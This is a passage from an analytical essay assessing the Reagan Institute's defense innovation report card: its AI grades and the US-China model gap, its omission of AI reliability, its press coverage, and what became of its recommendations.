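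The B+ is still easier to defend than the old A-. The rubric reserves an A for the best performance in the world, and China now leads in several of the fields the Institute examined. The grade probably should have fallen earlier and more gradually.

### How large is the American lead in AI?

The AI data in the 2026 edition were already old when it came out, because the Institute publishes in March and Stanford usually publishes the AI Index in April. Each report card therefore relies on an index that is nearly a year old. The counts of 40 and 15 models are from 2024, and the 1.7% gap can only be from the first months of 2025. Publishing two months later would fix most of this by letting the Institute use the new index.

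The next index came out on April 13, 2026, and put the top American model 2.7% ahead as of March (MeriTalk, 2026). The gap had grown slightly from the Institute's figure of 1.7%, though press coverage described it as "effectively closed" or, in Fortune, nearly closed (Rogelberg, 2026). Most of the narrowing happened between early 2024 and early 2025, and the lead has changed hands several times since.

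These percentages compare scores on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and a model from ByteDance had 1,464, according to The Next Web. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower score. But the scale's starting point is arbitrary, so only the difference in points is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing which model people prefer.

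It is more useful to turn the difference into a win rate. On the standard formula for such ratings, a model that leads by *d* points should win this share of direct comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a 39-point lead, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, which is a real but small advantage. The lead also doesn't measure how well the models do on military tasks, where an armed force might care more about security, speed or performance on classified data.

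The United States has a much larger lead on other measures. Its private AI investment was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, although this excludes state money, which matters more in China. It also hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country. The report card doesn't count data centers, even though computing power limits both who can build a model and how many people can use it.

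The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, however, has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. This measure would fit naturally in Talent Base, where the Institute already grades the supply of foreign talent but mostly uses visa figures for all occupations.

### Nobody grades whether the AI works

The Institute has graded AI on leadership, money and adoption. None of the 21 criteria in the 2023 and 2024 editions, or the 23 in the later two, covers whether military AI is reliable or safe. The closest is the criterion on technical standards, which also mentions "governance frameworks". The AI evidence for that criterion consists of items such as a Senate bill on standards in 2025 and a program to export American AI in 2026. The Institute did note that GenAI.mil meets a Pentagon security standard, but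 that standard covers data protection, not the accuracy of the answers.

The Institute already uses performance in the field as evidence, even though a report card on innovation can't cover everything and other parts of the government test weapons. The Institute marked down American drones because they did badly in Ukraine. An AI system that misidentifies targets, or that soldiers refuse to trust, is a failure of modernization in the same sense.

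The AI Index, which the Institute already uses for model counts, also has data on safety and reliability. Stanford HAI reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, still failed about one attempt in three. Newer models will have changed that number, so it is worth tracking every year. AI News (2026) highlighted the index's safety findings and argued that the gap between what models can do and how rigorously anyone evaluates them for harm had widened.

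The omission matters most for edge AI, the one AI system the Institute specifically asked the Pentagon to fund in 2026. Edge AI runs on a drone, vehicle or other device in the field, without a dependable link to a data center. The Institute argued that current investment is "overly concentrated on permissive, connected environments", meaning places where networks work and nobody is jamming them. The military case for edge AI is strong because an enemy will try to cut network links first. The budget case is harder to judge because the Institute didn't show how AI spending divides between connected and edge systems, or say how much more the Pentagon should spend. Anduril and AeroVironment, which both have executives on the advisory board, sell autonomous systems that could benefit.

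The Institute asked for edge AI that can "function in degraded, disconnected, and contested conditions". When a device loses its link, its operator can no longer notice or correct its mistakes, but the Institute did not propose a test for whether the system makes good decisions in that situation.

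## Has Washington used the report card?

Washington notices the report card every March, but there is little evidence that Congress or the Pentagon has relied on it. Parts of several recommendations later became law or policy, though in each case someone else was asking for much the same thing, usually earlier and often with more power to get it.

### The summit and the press

Before the first edition, Hoff described a modest goal in Inside Defense's *Reagan Institute to hold defense innovation summit in DC*. She hoped for "a real conversation" about the indicators with the lowest grades. The main setting for that conversation is the Institute's annual summit in Washington, usually held the day after the report card is published.

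Senior defense officials have spoken at the Reagan Institute's summit. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks gave the keynote in 2024 and then talked with Zakheim on stage, according to the institute. Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of purchasing, spoke in 2026. These appearances don't show that either official uses the report card's grades.

At the 2026 summit, the day after the Institute gave Defense Modernization another D, the Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, said the Navy's adoption of new technology was "where we want it to be", GovCIO Media reported. Duffey was closer to the Institute's view and admitted that the Pentagon no longer keeps pace with technology, but he was describing the Pentagon's own purchasing strategy, which had come out four months earlier.

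The Institute also briefs reporters, including at breakfasts of the Defense Writers Group, a Washington group for defense journalists, in 2025 and 2026. The articles that follow mostly lead with the bad grades:

- **2023:** Inside Defense led with the poor grades for Customer Clarity and Talent Base.
- **2024:** The F- for unstable funding led the coverage in Inside Defense, and The Washington Times (2024) called the budget process "a prime culprit". The D for modernization was the headline of Breaking Defense's *US defense modernization gets a ‘D’ grade in new report*. It was still the headline a month later, when Edwards (2024), in *Reagan Institute’s National Security Innovation Base Report Card Gives ‘D’ Grade*, summarized the findings for the trade site ExecutiveGov.
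- **2025:** Glenn (2025), in *Reagan Institute gives mixed grades to U.S. military in latest ‘report card’*, a Washington Times article, opened with budget dysfunction again. Breaking Defense's *Tech bros to the rescue?* (2025) focused on the difficulty of mass production.
- **2026:** GovCIO Media and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Efforts to Boost Industrial Base Not Moving the Needle Yet* both contrasted the Pentagon's ambitious plans with its slow progress in fielding equipment.

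By Hoff's standard, this is a success. Reporters talk about the indicators at the bottom of the list, which is what she wanted.

However, none of these articles quotes an independent expert on whether a grade is right. The Washington Times came closest in 2024, when it quoted Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, but he was talking about the size of the Pentagon's budget request.

AI was a minor theme in most years. Inside Defense in 2023 and The Washington Times in 2024 mentioned it only in passing. It got the most attention in 2025, when Breaking Defense reported the Institute's count of notable American and Chinese models. The same article reported that quarterly venture investment in defense-related fields had risen from $4.4 billion to $14.7 billion during 2024, almost entirely because of interest in AI. That year, Hoff also singled out AI research as a reason for the A- in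 Innovation Leadership. In 2026, that grade fell and the Institute reported a much smaller American lead in model performance, but neither GovCIO Media nor Air & Space Forces Magazine mentioned AI models.

### Who cites it?

The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, is the clearest repeat user of the report card. It has published articles on at least two editions and used both to argue for public research funding.

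In *Latest Reagan Institute Report Card Finds Public Investments in R&D, Basic Science*, Agarwal concluded that the "message is clear" and that the country must invest more in public research. The steady fall in the grade for public research supports that argument fairly well. The recommendations support it less, since none of the seven in the edition Agarwal covered would increase research funding. The one about laboratories is to review which work the government should consolidate, restructure or move toward commercial models, which could mean less money for some laboratories.

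The headline of the article on the previous edition said that the report card "suggests improving government research funding", which was not among that year's six recommendations either. Agarwal disclosed in *Reagan Institute Gives America's National Security Innovation Ecosystem Mixed Grades* that an AAU officer sat on the advisory board. The 2026 article did not mention this, although he was still a member.

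Companies also use the report card as an introduction to the field. *Innovation and National Security* (2026), a blog post by an employee of the defense software company Onebrief, recommended reading the whole document closely. The employee, who had come from Google, found the report card helpful for understanding how traditional contractors and newer companies fit together, and highlighted its evidence on the Pentagon's AI priorities. This is a sensible use, because the report card gathers a lot of scattered data in about 40 pages, and a newcomer can benefit from it without trusting the grades.

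McKinsey's *The state of US national security innovation* (2026) calls the report card an "authoritative benchmark", and the Institute uses similar language. Both organizations helped make the report card, so their descriptions aren't evidence that others treat it as authoritative.

Clear uses of the report card in Congress are much harder to find. The nearest case is a June 2025 hearing on defense purchasing, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Clearing the Path* (2025). Snelgrove, the report card's outside expert, was one of four witnesses. The chairman introduced him as a senior fellow at the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, and didn't mention the report card. A member put three documents into the record: a GAO report and two pieces from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, and its magazine.

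People at the hearing made several of the Institute's main complaints without relying on its data. Margaret Boatner of the Aerospace Industries Association said the average major program took 11 years to deliver, and asked for predictable, on-time funding. Suhas Subramanyam, the subcommittee's top Democrat, cited conversations with companies in saying that continuing resolutions were hurting innovation. He also warned that staff cuts at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office could send badly tested technology to the field, a risk the report card doesn't grade.

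Outside criticism of the report card is scarce too. People in the field may agree with it, or they may think it isn't worth attacking because its grades have no direct consequences. Nobody at the Pentagon loses money when Defense Modernization gets a D, for example, whereas a university that falls in a ranking may lose students.

### What happened to the recommendations?

The first four editions of the report card contain 24 numbered recommendations. Many are too broad to score, such as the 2023 call for "bigger, bolder" investments, but five are specific enough, or close enough to a later policy, to track.

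| Recommendation | Edition | What followed | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ways to finance growing defense companies | 2023 | A Pentagon office gained the power to lend, then $200 billion in loan authority | The Pentagon, House members |
| Full and lasting funds for Replicator | 2024 | The program had no guaranteed funding beyond 2025 | Hicks, who led the program |
| Shared classified facilities | 2024 | Congress authorized them in 2024 and added $100 million in 2025 | Startups and other suppliers |
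| Green card recapture | 2024, 2025 | No program by March 2025; dropped from the 2026 recommendations | Supporters of broader immigration bills |
| Unmanned systems as a service | 2025 | No clear result | Congress, through an existing pilot program |

The report card's best claim to influence concerns **classified facilities**. A company needs an approved secure space to do classified work, and building one is a heavy burden for a startup that has no classified contract yet. In March 2024 the Reagan Institute proposed a pilot that would let companies share such space. Congress authorized shared facilities in the NDAA that December, and the 2025 reconciliation law provided $100 million for them.

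The idea had support elsewhere, though. Dale Swartz of McKinsey told Breaking Defense in 2024 that startups had complained about access to classified space in dozens of interviews, and the recommendation itself cited recent surveys of companies. Congress could have heard about the problem directly from suppliers. The new law hasn't solved the problem yet. In 2026 the Reagan Institute said that the Pentagon "must urgently accelerate" a nationwide network, and cited an estimate that over half of the country's secure rooms don't meet the standards against electronic eavesdropping.

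**The loan powers** are worth far more money but have a weaker link to the report card. In 2023 the Reagan Institute asked Congress and the Pentagon to explore "other financial mechanisms" for growing companies. It named neither loans nor the Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon had recently created to attract private money to important technologies. The office didn't need the recommendation to pursue loans. The Department of Defense's *FY2024 Investment Strategy for the Office of Strategic Capital* put its initial emphasis on loans and loan guarantees, and members of Congress proposed the necessary powers in a House bill in July 2023.

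Congress then allowed the office's director, in *Sec 903 FY24 NDAA* (2024), to make and guarantee loans up to limits Congress sets in advance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Some Ideas for the Office of Strategic Capital* (2025) put the original loan authority at just over $900 million and the authority after the 2025 reconciliation law at $200 billion. That is a huge increase, but the 2023 recommendation was so broad that almost any new financing program would have fit it.

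Replicator shows that an endorsement can do little when a program loses its sponsor. Hicks announced the drone program in 2023 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over two fiscal years. The day before she gave the keynote at its summit, the Institute urged full funding for fiscal 2025 and steady funding across the Pentagon's five-year plan. Hicks left office in January 2025, and the program's long-term funding remained uncertain.

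**Green card recapture** would issue green cards that Congress authorized in earlier years but the government never gave out, including more than 100,000 after the pandemic. The House had already passed a broader version in 2021 as part of the Build Back Better bill, which died in the Senate. When the Reagan Institute repeated the proposal in 2025, it wrote that the need "continues to grow".

In 2026 the Institute called new restrictions on recruiting foreign scientists and engineers part of an "existential risk" to production and innovation, but none of its seven recommendations dealt with immigration. The three earlier editions had all included an immigration recommendation. The Institute may have decided that such a proposal had no chance, which would be understandable, but it offered no remedy for the foreign talent criterion, which it graded D-.

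**Unmanned systems as a service** means that the military pays a company to provide drones and keep them updated, rather than buying a fixed design. The Institute based its proposal on a pilot program that Congress had already created in the fiscal 2024 NDAA. Two months before the 2025 report card, the Defense Innovation Board's *A Pathway to Scaling Unmanned Weapon Systems* (2025) had also called for large numbers of unmanned systems and more flexible funding. The board, an outside panel that advises the Pentagon, had interviewed more than 150 people in the field. The Pentagon has since moved faster on drones, but the LUCAS attack drone, one of the Institute's best examples in 2026, is a weapon the military buys and uses up rather than a service.

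### Did the report card cause any of this?

Purchasing reform looks like the Institute's biggest success, judging by timing alone. The Institute's first recommendation in 2025 was to cut the rules and delays that slow military buying. By the end of that year, Hegseth had announced his overhaul and Congress had passed an NDAA focused on purchasing.

But the Institute had endorsed other people's plans. One was a proposal by Senator Roger Wicker, who, as chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was in a much better position to pass it. The other came from a commission that Congress had created to study Pentagon budgeting. Air & Space Forces Magazine also noted that Hegseth's strategy included changes experts had wanted for years, such as ending the slow process for approving military requirements.

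In 2025, Zakheim told reporters that the Institute had settled its recommendations before Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to redirect $50 billion. He didn't claim credit, but called the recommendations "highly complementary" to the new administration's plans, which is probably the fairest description of the relationship.

Some overlap between the report card's recommendations and government policy is unavoidable, because the Institute consults officials and executives and then publishes ideas that many of them already support. When one of these ideas becomes law, the report card may have helped, or the idea may have been about to pass anyway.

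The Institute gave its harshest grade, an F-, for late budgets. Hoff told Breaking Defense in 2024 that the aim was to say that "Congress is moving in the wrong direction". The grade got plenty of press coverage, but Congress still passed its next budgets late, and the government shut down in 2025. Green card recapture, which lawmakers were also reluctant to take up, made no progress. The recommendations that did better mostly already had the support of the Pentagon, the defense industry or a powerful committee chair.

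The report card could have influence that leaves no public trace. Snelgrove has worked in the Air Force, the Pentagon and Congress, and several advisers once held senior jobs there. A conversation with a committee's staff can matter more than a citation. But Snelgrove and the advisers could make the same argument without the report card, so its effect would be hard to separate from that of their connections.

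The main 2026 recommendation, to expand advance market commitments, has the same problem. In these commitments, the government promises to buy a product later if it meets set requirements, so a company can build a factory before it has a final contract. The Institute asked Congress for "clear legislative authority" to expand the practice. Snelgrove, however, told reporters that the Pentagon already had the authority but hadn't used it at scale, and that Hegseth had highlighted the idea in his purchasing memos.

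The two positions are compatible if the main obstacle is money. Congress usually funds the Pentagon one year at a time, so a promise to buy missiles in 2030 depends on that year's budget. The Institute also asked for more flexible appropriations, which may be the more important half of the recommendation. Zakheim similarly warned that the Pentagon would spend the proposed $1.5 trillion defense budget less efficiently if the increase came in a single year.

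The fiscal 2027 NDAA was the obvious place for these ideas. In March 2026 leading lawmakers, including House Armed Services Committee chairman Mike Rogers, said it would focus on the defense industrial base. A provision on advance market commitments would still be weak evidence of the report card's influence, because the defense secretary endorsed them before the report card did. The proposed apprenticeship program for defense manufacturing would also be weak evidence, because the Institute modeled it partly on a training program the Navy already supports. Better evidence would be a bill or committee report that cites the report card, or a provision that copies a detail found only there.
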